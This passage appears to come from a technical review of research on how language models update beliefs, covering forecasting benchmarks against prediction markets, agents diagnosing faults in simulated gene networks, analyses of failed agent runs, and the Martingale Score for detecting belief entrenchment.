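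The claim about direction is more favorable than the results support. The researchers classified each change in forecast as up, down or unchanged, and the models matched the crowd in 21% to 35% of cases, while random guessing among the three labels would match in 33%. Reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts. When the researchers asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, the best model matched the crowd 49% of the time, so part of the difficulty was expressing a judgment as two separate probabilities.

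The answer scale probably made the models' agreement with the crowd look worse than it was. Models answered with a whole number from 1 to 10, but any change in the crowd's forecast counted as movement. If the crowd's forecast rose from 70% to 73% and a model answered 7 both times, the researchers scored a disagreement, although 7 was the closest answer each time.

Yuan and colleagues also tried a measure based on token probabilities, but it averages the probabilities of the tokens in the model's answer rather than using the probability of "yes". If a model answers "no" both before and after reading an article, and the article increases its confidence in that answer, this measure rises even though the model now considers the event less likely.

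The evidence that the models changed their forecasts too little is also indirect. The main measure is the squared difference between the model's change and the crowd's, and the models' scores correspond to a typical gap of 15 to 17 points. If the crowd moves 15 points, a model that stays still gets the same score as one that moves 30 points in the same direction. All six models had similar scores, as they would if they had hardly moved, but Yuan and colleagues do not report the score of a forecaster that never moves.

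They also rescaled the crowd's probabilities with a formula that leaves 50% unchanged but turns 100% into 73%. A rise from 50% to 90% then counts as 20 points, while a fall from 50% to 10% counts as 41.

The crowd also had more evidence than the model, which saw one headline. The change in the crowd's forecast reflects everything since the question opened, including other articles, users' comments and the passage of time. If six developments moved the crowd from 40% to 70%, a model that read about one of them and moved from 40% to 45% may have updated by the right amount.

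Yuan and colleagues partly tested this by giving the reasoning models all the headlines collected up to that date. Agreement on direction fell from 35% to 32% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 34% to 30% for the 8-billion-parameter one. With the added headlines, the models also reported a change more often when the crowd had not moved. A shortage of headlines therefore does not explain their poor agreement with the crowd. EvolveCast is good evidence that these small models do not revise forecasts as a crowd does, but weaker evidence that their main fault is revising too little.

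### More articles, higher forecasts

A later study of similarly small models, *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026), found an error in the other direction. It tested forecasters built on Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-8B on 500 questions with known outcomes, and only 15% of the events in question had happened. The forecasters searched a news archive, kept the articles they rated relevant, condensed them into bullet points and then gave a probability.

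The average forecast was 20% when the main Qwen forecaster had no documents and 46% when it had three to five. This seems to compare different questions, because some attract more coverage than others. A fairer comparison uses all 500 questions with and without retrieval:

| Forecaster | Average forecast without news | Average forecast with news | Brier score without news | Brier score with news |
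|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 33% | 49% | 0.159 | 0.250 |
| Hermes | 42% | 48% | 0.192 | 0.226 |

Both started too high and moved further from the true rate of 15%. With news, Qwen scored no better than always forecasting 50%, while always forecasting 15% would have scored 0.127. The articles contained some useful information, since Qwen became slightly better at ranking events that happened above events that did not, but its forecasts rose too much overall.

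One possible reason is that news is selective. Newspapers report merger talks more often than they report the absence of talks. Suppose such reports appear before 90% of mergers that happen and 70% of those that fall through. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.3, so a report should raise a prior of 15% to 18%. A model that uses a likelihood ratio of 4 will reach 41%.

The number of articles also seems to matter. When Lu and Zhang had Qwen forecast separately from each article, and once with no article, and then took the median, its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.222. They also added five balanced articles on each question's topic. This raised the average forecast by 3 to 7 points, depending on the forecaster, though balanced articles should have had little effect on average. With the added articles, 30% of the main Qwen forecaster's forecasts below 50% rose above it, and 17% of those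 above 50% fell below it. Rerunning it without new articles moved 12% of forecasts across 50%.

Publisher labels made almost no difference to the forecasts. The same one-sided articles moved forecasts by about 21 points whether the label named a major news agency, an obscure website or one of the outlets most common in the archive. Jhang's laboratory finding that models discount a sentence introduced with "someone said" therefore did not carry over to publishers in this pipeline. The pipeline may explain this as much as the models do, because condensing articles into bullet points could separate a claim from its source before the final forecast.

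Using Bayes' rule explicitly does not necessarily improve forecasts. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports that forecasts were less accurate when a program combined likelihood ratios estimated by a model than when the model revised its probability freely. If a model overestimates the strength of the evidence in each article, multiplying its likelihood ratios will compound the error.

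### Models against market prices

Larger models have looked cautious compared with markets. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark that uses questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Every model receives the same news sources and current market prices. For contracts that paid out in a sample of 100 events, most of the models' probabilities were lower than the market prices. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave probabilities near 100% even when the market did, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the price.

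Yang and colleagues describe this as conservatism caused by the added news sources, but the plot includes only events that happened. A forecaster who subtracted five points from every price would look conservative on that plot, although the same habit would push low probabilities closer to zero for events that did not happen.

GPT-5 was more cautious than the market on the plotted contracts, but judged by outcomes, its forecasts in general were not too cautious. Across 1,367 events, mostly in sport, its stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by an average of 4.2 points, compared with 6.9 points for the market. Their Brier scores were almost equal, at 0.184 for GPT-5 and 0.187 for the market.

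The comparison also depends on timing. Several leading models beat the market when the outcome was far off, but the market overtook them in the last hours. The researchers attribute this to traders' faster access to breaking news. A study of forecasts from the last day would therefore be more likely than a study of forecasts made weeks earlier to find that models changed their forecasts too little.

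Prices are an imperfect standard too, because betting markets overreact to weak early signals and underreact to strong late ones. A model could in principle correct such errors. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) tested whether models could use company news to tell which part of a day's share price movement would last and which would reverse. None could do so reliably.

### Recent headlines and rumours

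Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, looked for the kinds of mistakes that news can cause. They gave four models 150 questions from 2025, first without news and then with up to ten news excerpts published before each question opened. In one case, a model correctly predicted that the S&P 500 share index would not be above 6,050 on June 13, but changed its answer after reading about record highs, which Karkar and Chopra call recency bias. In another, a model correctly predicted that American tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June, but changed its answer after reading headlines that called such a rise likely, which they describe as overweighting rumours.

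The third mistake was about what the question referred to, not how to weigh evidence. A model was asked whether applications for a programme called MATS would open in March, and at first it recognised MATS as an academic programme. After a search returned pages about the Mid-America Trucking Show, it answered about the trucking show instead.

These cases show that such mistakes happen, but not how often. A forecaster who updates perfectly will sometimes change a correct answer to a wrong one, because good evidence can point the wrong way. To show a bias, researchers would have to count the changes in both directions. The accuracy figures do this indirectly:

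| Model | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63% | 59% |

Each difference amounts to only three to six questions. The differences within subjects were larger, with DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on entertainment falling from 68% to 40% and GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance rising from 40% to 68%. GPT-5, the newest model, did not become less accurate in any of the six subjects, but with 25 questions per subject, this is weak evidence that the problem no longer affected it.

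### What a forecaster remembers

*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on the size of updates. Every two days, the researchers recorded the results that four commercial search services returned for 150 open questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. Once the outcomes were known, they replayed the recordings to models in order. Recording in advance matters because web pages change. When the researchers repeated searches after the event, using one service's date filter, the results all but stated the outcome for 92% of the questions they sampled. In a study that searches afterwards, such leaks could look like skilful updating.

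Tao and colleagues measured how much the forecasts of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash moved between dates compared with the market price. The model did not have access to that price. The researchers kept its evidence source the same and varied what it retained from earlier dates.

| What the model retained | Size of updates relative to the market's | Updates in the market's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Previous forecast, reasons and notes | 0.76 | 59% |
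| Previous forecast and reasons | 0.83 | 59% |
| All earlier articles but no earlier forecast | 0.91 | 49% |
| Nothing | 1.24 | 50% |

The same model therefore moved less than the market with one kind of memory and more than the market with none. Part of the reason is that a model with no memory bases each forecast on a different set of search results, so its probability jumps when articles enter or drop out of those results. Letting it reread all earlier articles accounts for about two thirds of the drop from 1.24 to 0.76. Random variation between forecasts also counts as movement, and the updates without memory matched the market's direction only half the time, so many of them were probably noise.

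Showing the model its previous forecast made it revise even less. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' laboratory finding that models are less likely to change an answer they can see. In ForecastGym, the more stable forecasts were also slightly more accurate. The average Brier score over all dates was 0.228 with notes and 0.237 without memory. But in Zeng and Zhang's study of intensive-care patients, showing a model its earlier estimate made the new one worse more often than better. The laboratory finding seems to predict that a model will revise less when it can see its earlier forecast, but not whether the new forecast will be more accurate.

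Notes can also preserve a mistake. Before the September meeting of Norway's central bank, all four main models in the study lowered their probability of an interest-rate rise as they kept emphasizing softer inflation in their notes. The market price rose, and the bank raised the rate. On another question, about whether a review score would exceed 90, the models were right to move further than the market. After scores above 90 appeared online the day after release, they raised their probabilities sharply, while the market stayed below 50%.

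In a separate test, Tao and colleagues showed Gemini the market price. Its forecasts moved about halfway to the price, which made them more accurate, but still less accurate than the price alone. A forecast that weighted the market at 80% and the average of four models at 20% was also slightly worse than the price. On these questions, Gemini should have moved almost all the way to the price. This is clearer evidence of under-updating than the comparison of movements, because the price gave the model the market's information.

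*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) found that agents searching a growing news archive stuck more closely to earlier forecasts. The agents predicted events from January to March 2026 and could revise their answers each day. When the researchers started every agent with the weakest agent's forecasts, all of them improved on those forecasts. But none, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, reached the score for making no forecasts at all, even though feedback during the test showed that their forecasts were scoring badly.

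GPT-5.5 named the right outcome on 24.8% of questions when it revised its forecasts over the three months, compared with 31.2% when it made a fresh forecast the day before each answer became known. Attachment to old forecasts may explain part of this gap. But the agent making fresh forecasts also had the advantage of considering one question at a time, while the agent revising its forecasts had to decide which of many needed attention.

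### Why studies reach opposite verdicts

Models seem to under-update partly because the markets they are compared with have more evidence. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared models with Manifold, another prediction market, on 208 questions. The models' average forecast had a Brier score 2.7 times that of the final market price. The final price reflected news from after the models' training ended, but this explains only part of the gap. The models' score was still 2.0 times that of the market price at the latest training cutoff among them.

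Giving models search tools narrows this difference but does not remove it. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed 230 events to 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. With news but no memory, the models had an average Brier score of 0.670 in the first third of each event and 0.606 in the final third. The market's score improved from 0.597 to 0.438. (These scores are higher than those above because most questions had more than two possible answers.) The models improved most between dates when more new evidence appeared, so they were responding to it. Ye and colleagues caution that the market may have reflected information missing from the news archive.

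Tao and colleagues tried to separate missing evidence from misread evidence. They took the cases in which models trailed the market most, told Gemini the outcomes, and had it identify the fact that would have helped in each. Gemini attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models had not seen as to information they had misread. In one case, the search results contained projections of first-week album sales of at most 46,000, while traders were almost certain that sales would exceed 50,000. The album sold 61,000, but a model that stayed sceptical was responding reasonably to what it had read.

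Some models did misread the news. One question asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week, and every model had read that limits on the canal allowed at most 226. Only a total of exactly 226 would have met the condition, yet three models put the chance between 43% and 60%, compared with the market's 6%.

The mix of questions can also hide an error. Only 15% of Lu and Zhang's questions resolved yes, so neglecting the base rate greatly reduced accuracy. For ForecastGym, Tao and colleagues excluded markets priced below 10% or above 90%, and 46.5% of their questions resolved yes. A model that drifts towards 50% loses little accuracy on such a set. Similarly, experiments in the 1960s could not reveal base-rate neglect because their bags of chips were equally likely. Lu and Zhang's small models became less accurate when they read news, while all four main models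 in ForecastGym became more accurate. The different mixes of questions make it hard to tell how much of this difference comes from better models.

Model size probably matters too. Bini and colleagues found that smaller models made more human-like errors when forecasting a series of numbers. Size can also change the direction of the error. When Yuan and colleagues asked models directly which way a headline should move a forecast, the 1.5-billion-parameter model often output "up" when the crowd's forecast had moved down or not at all, while the two larger models tended to output "still".

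A finished forecasting product may not share its underlying model's errors. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that averages several runs, has another agent reconcile their disagreements and then corrects the probabilities statistically. The system matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on the benchmark ForecastBench. On heavily traded markets, its forecasts were less accurate than the market price but added useful information when combined with it. If the final correction is well chosen, it may remove a consistent tendency to update too little or too much before a user sees the forecast.

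The most direct claims about under-updating and over-updating on news come from studies of models that few people would now choose for serious forecasting. Yuan and colleagues used models with at most 8 billion parameters, as did Lu and Zhang. Prophet Arena's comparison with market prices covers leading models from 2025. Among 2026 models, Tao and colleagues measured the size of updates only for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which they chose for its speed and cost. They also tested the accuracy of the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, but not how far its forecasts moved between dates.

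## Agents that gather their own evidence

Forecasting systems mostly read what a search returns. An agent that runs an investigation also decides what evidence to collect by choosing which tests to run. It must then notice which results matter and work out what each possible explanation predicted. In most laboratory tasks, the experimenter does all of this and states the likelihoods, which models with a reasoning mode combine almost exactly. If an agent fails at any of these earlier steps, it can look as if it updated badly.

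### A hidden fault in an invented organism

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, tested the same seven models on both isolated questions and complete investigations. The models had to find a fault in a simulated organism, a network of 20 genes that raise or lower one another's activity. Three external signals feed into the network. The agent cannot see the network, only three readings that are near 0.5 in a healthy organism. In a faulty one, a gene is stuck at high or low activity, or a signal is permanently on, and at least one reading is outside its healthy range.

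The agent can run up to 31 experiments, enough to test every gene once with a few to spare. In each experiment, it can block a gene, weaken it, push it to maximum activity or switch on a signal, and it then sees the three readings. It names the fault when it is ready, and must do so before trying a rescue, an intervention meant to bring the readings back to normal. This order prevents it from finding a rescue by trial and error and guessing the fault from that.

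The gene names are invented, so the agent cannot rely on a textbook answer, unlike the agents that Zhang and Li gave reversed data files. In 320 paired sessions, replacing the invented names with real human gene names made no difference.

Every model rescued organisms more often than it diagnosed them correctly. On 20 organisms of medium difficulty, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both rescued all 20, but Opus correctly diagnosed only 55% and Sonnet 35%. *LUCA* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026), which describes the simulated environment, reports a session in which Opus rescued an organism despite misdiagnosing it. After 21 experiments, Opus concluded that gene G012 was stuck high, when in fact gene G018 was stuck low. Blocking G012 compensated for the fault and returned every reading to normal, so anyone judging Opus by its action alone would have wrongly concluded that its belief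 was correct.

### Evidence in hand, wrong diagnosis

Because the researchers built the organisms, they could simulate every fault and every experiment, including experiments the agent never ran. In 53 of 60 organisms, the available experiments could separate the true fault from every rival that produced the same starting readings. In 43 organisms, they could separate it from at least one such rival. In 91% of sessions on those 43, the agent ran at least one experiment that ruled out a rival in this way before giving its diagnosis, but the diagnosis was right in only 30% of these sessions. Agents typically ran 16 more experiments after first seeing this evidence, so it did not come too late to use. Longer investigations were no more accurate. Models were right 26% of the time when they ran more experiments than their own median and 29% of the time when they ran fewer.

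The 91% is only slightly higher than random choice would produce. About 19% of the available experiments separate the true fault from a rival, so ten experiments picked at random would include at least one of these about 88% of the time. Agents picked such experiments 24% of the time, only slightly more often than chance. They mostly found the decisive evidence by running many tests.

The figure also overstates the evidence the agents had. An experiment counts if it separates the true fault from any one rival, even if the agent settled on a different rival. In one session, an agent tested gene G008 in three ways. Each result fitted the true fault better than G008, but none of the agent's single-gene tests met the researchers' threshold for telling the two apart. The agent diagnosed G008 and ran a decisive experiment only afterwards.

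More seriously, Gogleva and colleagues identified the decisive experiments with full knowledge of the network, while an agent had to learn the network from the same few results. *LUCA* acknowledges that different networks can fit the same results. Nobody has calculated how often a perfect reasoner would find the fault from these records, so it is unclear how far 30% is below the best achievable score.

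In 14 of the organisms, only the true fault fits the starting readings. Agents diagnosed 31% of these correctly. Every wrong answer named a fault that would have produced clearly different readings from those the agent saw before its first experiment. An agent that knew which readings its diagnosis implied would have rejected it, but it would have needed a good model of the network to know this.

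### From one result to a whole investigation

To find which step fails, the researchers cut off one real investigation of each of the 43 organisms just before the diagnosis. Opus 4.6 had carried out 42 of these investigations. All seven models then answered questions about the same organisms, with less help each time.

The easiest question gave the model two candidate faults, the reading each predicted, and the reading the experiment produced, then asked which fault the result supported. A second version also assigned the model a working hypothesis and asked whether to keep it. The next question showed the full log, typically 22 experiments, with both candidates' predictions for each experiment. The researchers then removed the predictions but still named the two candidates. Finally, they removed the candidates too, so the model had to name the fault from the log alone. The last column below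 gives each model's accuracy in its own live investigations of the same organisms.

| Model | One result, predictions given | Full log, predictions given | Full log, two candidates only | Full log only | Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 65% | 58% | 58% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 58% | 47% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% | 70% | 49% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 98% | 74% | 37% | 9% |
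| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 91% | 56% | 42% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% | 95% | 51% | 51% | 16% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 100% | 88% | 53% | 77% | 26% |

When the comparison was explicit, models almost always dropped their working hypothesis after a decisive result against it. Six of the seven did so every time, and DeepSeek V3 did so 94% of the time, though it also abandoned about a quarter of the hypotheses that the result supported. Even when the decisive result was in a long log, accuracy was between 88% and 100% if the predictions were there to compare.

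Accuracy fell to between 51% and 74% when the models had to work out the predictions themselves. Guessing between two candidates would give 50%, so several models did little better than chance. Accuracy also fell with logs from Qwen 3.5 instead of Opus, from 84–95% when the models were given the predictions to 37–72% when they were not.

In the last two columns, the Claude models did about as well live as they did from the log, which is unsurprising, since the log was mostly Opus's work. The other models did much better with Opus's log than with the evidence they had collected themselves. GPT-4o, for example, went from 9% to 37%. So a good part of the weaker models' failure comes from the tests they chose rather than from how they updated on the results.

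Qwen's results fit this account less well. It named the true fault from the log alone 77% of the time, but picked it out of two candidates only 53% of the time. The open question should be much harder, because there are up to 43 possible faults, but perhaps it allows a shortcut. If a gene is stuck at high activity, pushing it higher should change nothing, while blocking it should change the readings. A reasoner can spot this contrast without modelling the rest of the network. In the live investigations, agents that had tested the true cause in both directions diagnosed it correctly 71% of the time, compared with 4% when they had tested it in only one. Gogleva and colleagues caution that an agent may test a gene more thoroughly because it already suspects that gene.

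The researchers also capped answers to the questions about full logs at 1,024 tokens, which left little room to work out two sets of predictions for 22 experiments. Models that reason at length in ordinary use might do better.

### Switching on results that mean nothing

The researchers also included 43 results that could not separate the two candidates, because the candidates' predictions differed by at most 0.03. The prompt warned that readings often deviate from a correct prediction by up to about 0.05. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, a reading that exactly matches one prediction and misses the other by 0.03 has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which should move a 50% belief to about 55%.

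Models labeled such a result undetermined only 30% to 53% of the time, and usually chose whichever prediction was numerically closer. When they had a working hypothesis, they switched to the other candidate in 5 to 13 of the 43 cases, depending on the model. The prompt didn't specify how confident they should be in the working hypothesis, so a switch is not always a large error. Still, the models switched hypotheses too readily on these questions, even though they had failed to use decisive evidence in a live investigation.

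### Is this under-updating?

The graded questions suggest that a model has a fault other than under-updating when it holds decisive evidence and keeps the wrong diagnosis, even though this looks like an extreme case of under-updating.

In the G008 session, the decisive experiment produced a reading of 0.60, whereas a fault in G008 predicts 0.79. Suppose the true fault predicts 0.60, the noise is as above, and an agent starts out 80% sure of G008 against the true fault. The likelihood ratio is well over 1,000 against G008, so the agent's confidence in G008 should fall to 0.3%. Now suppose the agent miscalculates G008's prediction as 0.62. It then computes a likelihood ratio of only 1.08, and its confidence falls from 80% to 79%. A researcher who knew the true predictions would estimate an evidence weight of about 0.01, even though the agent followed Bayes' rule exactly.

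This is the misperception explanation from the 1960s debate about conservatism. Gogleva and colleagues in effect tested it by supplying the correct predictions, and most of the error disappeared.

The name matters because a developer who thinks an agent under-updates might train or instruct it to give evidence more weight. In this example, doubling the evidence weight would lower the agent's confidence only to 77%. Errors in derived predictions can also push a belief in either direction. If the agent had mixed up the two predictions, it would treat the reading as overwhelming support for G008, and extra weight would make that error worse. Extra weight would also encourage the unwarranted switches on meaningless results.

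The live sessions don't establish "under-updating", even if the term refers only to where the belief ended up, whatever the cause, because the agents gave a single diagnosis at the end and no probabilities along the way. "Failure to derive predictions" better describes what the questions measured, although Qwen's results show that something else was also involved.

It also doesn't cover every failure in these organisms. A signal that is always on can produce the same readings as a gene that is always active. The agent can tell them apart by switching the signal on. If it was already on, nothing should change, and the agent can see this without knowing the network. In *LUCA*, Gogleva and colleagues report 56 sessions in which a signal was the true cause. Agents ran this test in 36 of them, yet only one session earned any credit, which was half marks for naming the right signal but the wrong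 type of fault. Perhaps the agents never seriously considered a signal, or ignored an experiment in which nothing happened. The researchers have since fixed problems in the environment that affect some of the results, so the numbers may change.

The study is also limited by its synthetic organisms and older models. Opus 4.6 is older than the Opus 5.5 that Zhang and Li tested, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Gogleva and colleagues do not claim that their failure rates carry over to real biology.

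### Ignored evidence in eight scientific domains

In a larger study, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight domains. Some tasks had a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required agents to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying the ions in a solution or working out a molecule's structure from its spectra. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open model gpt-oss-120b. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces (the written records of their runs) and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%.

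Those two percentages come from 626 traces, not from all 25,000 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and so on, then drew links between them. A trace counts as ignoring evidence if even one observation has no link to a later step. Under this rule, even an agent with only a 5% chance of leaving each observation unused would be counted as ignoring evidence in 68% of traces with 22 observations. Some observations, such as a routine list of files, also don't need to be used.

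The breakdown by task and model supports this doubt. The rate of ignored evidence was higher on tasks with a known procedure (82%) than on those that called for hypotheses (60%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored some evidence in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for gpt-oss-120b. But Claude performed best of all the models and most often revised its beliefs after refutation, in 41% of traces compared with 13% for gpt-oss-120b. It made more tool calls, which gave it more chances to leave evidence unused.

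The labelling may also have inflated the figure. Claude had instructions to leave out any link it was uncertain about, and each missing link can cause evidence the agent used to be counted as ignored. Human experts who checked 25 traces agreed with 96% of the labels Claude did assign, but that is weak evidence about whether it left out links.

The 26% also needs careful interpretation because it is a share of all traces, including those in which the first hypothesis was right and nothing refuted it. A closer measure of stubbornness is the share of traces in which the agent met a contradiction and neither revised its hypothesis nor proposed another. That share was 23% for Claude, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for gpt-oss-120b. The paper's appendix gives inconsistent figures for revision after refutation. One passage reports 4% for Claude and 1% for GPT-4o, while the table beside it lists 41% and 21%,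 so the percentages are best treated as rough.

Individual traces are more informative, and one shows that agents can fail for reasons other than being unable to derive predictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule and suspected an isopropyl ester. It used a tool to simulate that compound's spectrum, which showed a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three. The agent wrote that the compound was therefore not an isopropyl ester, but then attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester anyway. "Under-updating" seems a fair description, since the tool had supplied the prediction and the agent had noticed the conflict, though the agent may also have had no better candidate to submit.

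Ríos-García and colleagues also started agents partway through earlier runs. On the ion and spectrum tasks, one or two early steps from a successful run helped little or not at all, and agents improved only when given nearly the whole run. Starting near the end of a failed run cut their success rate to 12% or less. Models in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments similarly stuck to answers they could see, but an agent that continues a failed run on the ion task also has only what remains of a limited sample.

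### Ninety-five failed runs

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that required searching the web or running code. In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run ended. In 41 of these, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. These 60 runs make up 88% of the runs with contrary evidence. In one run, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

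Noticing a problem rarely helped. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, and some response followed in 34, usually a retry or a new plan, but none fully removed the error. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it, so the same loop recurred in another form.

The sample contains only failures, so the 88% is almost useless as an estimate of how often agents ignore evidence. For example, suppose agents encounter contrary evidence in 1,000 runs, act on it in 912, and recover in 900 of those. The other 12 runs fail, as do all 88 in which agents ignored the evidence. A researcher who collected only these 100 failures would find that agents ignored the evidence in 88% of them, although they did so in under 9% of all runs. The study can still show how failures happen. Many of the agents never mentioned the evidence at all, which suggests that they overlooked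 it rather than gave it too little weight.

Even that description depends on how a language model, Claude, read and annotated the records of every run. Wang and colleagues had no human annotators to compare it with. As a partial check, they compared the step where Claude placed the original error with the step that people had earlier marked as decisive, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of cases. Some runs also ended for reasons unrelated to the agents' reasoning. In 55% of the runs by one system, Magentic-One, a content filter crashed the agent in charge and the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had written, so those agents had less opportunity to act on what they had found.

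### Making agents write down their beliefs

If agents lose track of evidence, one remedy is to make them keep a record. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol to do this. An agent must register each hypothesis with a probability and a reason, and can change the probability only by attaching a piece of evidence. It can declare a hypothesis supported only at 80% or above, and refuted only at 20% or below. The system keeps every entry, so a person can later trace how each belief changed.

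They tested it with GPT-5.5 on questions about which crystal structures a computer model of atomic forces favors, and why. In one case the agent proposed an electronic explanation with 50% confidence and lowered that to 14% after testing, then proposed a refined version with 58% confidence and lowered that to 18%. An agent with planning tools instead of the protocol spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on belief updates. This difference is partly due to the setup, since the planning agent had no tool for recording beliefs and unwritten changes of mind would not count. They also ran each agent only three times.

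It is unclear whether the recorded beliefs are reliable, because the agent chose its own probabilities and also certified its own evidence. No hypothesis that started above 70% was refuted or even fell below 50%. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have reserved high priors for hypotheses that deserved them, or may not have tested those hypotheses severely. Hypotheses formed by merging earlier ones started at 81% on average, already above the threshold for support. The agents did check their final rules by predicting the structures of compounds they hadn't yet examined, but there is no comparison with the planning agent's accuracy.

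The graded questions suggest that recording an agent's beliefs would bring only modest gains, because models already revise a stated hypothesis correctly when they know what it predicts. Writing down that belief in G008 is at 80%, and then at 79%, would make the agent's reasoning easier to inspect, but it would not show that G008 predicted 0.79. A record should help more with the failures that Wang and colleagues describe, in which nobody mentioned the evidence. The agent would still have to link each result to a hypothesis. In one run with the older GPT-4.1, the agent carried out its computations but never linked any of them to a hypothesis.

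### Making agents commit to predictions

One remedy for the step that failed would be to make the agent state what each hypothesis predicts before it runs the test. *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by having the agent write each hypothesis as a set of equations for how every variable depends on the others. The equations produce the predictions, so the model does not have to imagine them. The agent keeps several rival sets, picks an experiment for which their predictions differ, and records each prediction. When a prediction fails, the agent revises the equations and checks the new version against all the earlier results.

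On 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws, this approach raised GPT-5.5's score for explaining the law from 52% to 75%. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the equations with hypotheses in ordinary prose, the score fell to 48%, slightly below the plain agent's. The drop is consistent with deriving predictions being the bottleneck, but prose also makes revised hypotheses harder to check against old results. On simulated gene networks, which are closer to Gogleva and colleagues' organisms, agents using GPT-5.6-Luna recovered the complete network 77% of the time, compared with 19% for the plain agent.

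Choosing the right test mattered just as much in the physics worlds. With equations but randomly chosen experiments, agents scored 47%. With the organisms that had hidden faults, by contrast, agents usually found decisive evidence by chance, probably because about one experiment in five was decisive.

These gains also count against Ríos-García and colleagues' conclusion that better software around a model cannot alone repair its reasoning. They found that this software explained only 1.5% of the variation in performance, but they compared two simple set-ups that differed mainly in how the model called its tools, and neither supplied the missing predictions.

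In *EvoBelief* (2026), each rival hypothesis has a prediction fixed before the test, so one measurement can support one rival and count against the others. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026), the agent labels how each observation bears on each hypothesis, then updates its probabilities from the labels. An agent that has misjudged what a hypothesis implies would presumably choose the wrong label, and even a careful update would carry that mistake into the probabilities.

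*From Prompts to Posteriors* suggests that reasoning models may make such belief-updating systems unnecessary, because they can already compute posteriors exactly. That may be right for systems that only do the arithmetic of Bayes' rule, but it doesn't apply to systems that help an agent work out the likelihoods. However, Zhao and colleagues tested their system only in simulations, where measurements are easy to make and a few equations govern everything the agent observes. An agent studying living cells might write its hypotheses as equations that make precise predictions, and all of them might be wrong because they leave out a variable that nobody had thought to measure.

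## How to test updating in real use

Researchers can test how a language model updates its beliefs even when they don't know how far those beliefs should have moved, as when the model investigates a fault or makes forecasts from the news. They can do this because Bayes' rule limits how beliefs may change over time, whatever the evidence turns out to be.

### Revisions that nobody can predict

The most useful constraint is the martingale property, under which a Bayesian's next belief equals, on average, the current one. A single piece of news may change the belief a lot, but the current belief doesn't predict the direction. A forecaster who is at 60% today and expects to be at 70% after tomorrow's news should say 70% now.

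The factory scanner from the first section shows why this holds. If 10% of parts are faulty, the scanner flags 260 out of 1,000, and each flagged part has a 31% chance of being faulty. For the other 740, the chance falls to 2.7%. The average chance over all 1,000 parts is still 10%.

The flawed reasoner in that section, with an evidence weight of 0.8 and a prior weight of 0.4, goes from 10% to 56% after a flag and to 12% without one. Its 10% beliefs therefore rise by an average of 13 points, to 23%, and its 90% beliefs fall by the same amount. Someone with a large record of its beliefs could discover this pattern without knowing anything about the scanner.

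### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this idea into a measure. They collect many pairs of earlier and later beliefs and fit a line:

change in belief = constant + (score × earlier belief)

A Bayesian scores 0. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall further, which He et al. call belief entrenchment. A negative score means beliefs tend to move towards the middle, which happens when a reasoner overreacts to new evidence or neglects its prior. The flawed reasoner would score about −0.33 on a mix of 10%, 50% and 90% priors.

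They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, in three domains. The table gives average scores when the models reasoned step by step.

| Domain | What the model judged | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Questions from Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.037 |
| Paper review | Whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews | 0.086 |
| r/ChangeMyView | Opinions that people had posted on a Reddit forum to invite counterarguments | 0.103 |

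Of the 54 combinations of model, domain and prompt, 51 had positive scores. Telling models to question their own views made almost no difference to the average. When a model debated a copy of itself, the forecasting scores were mostly slightly negative, and none differed significantly from 0.

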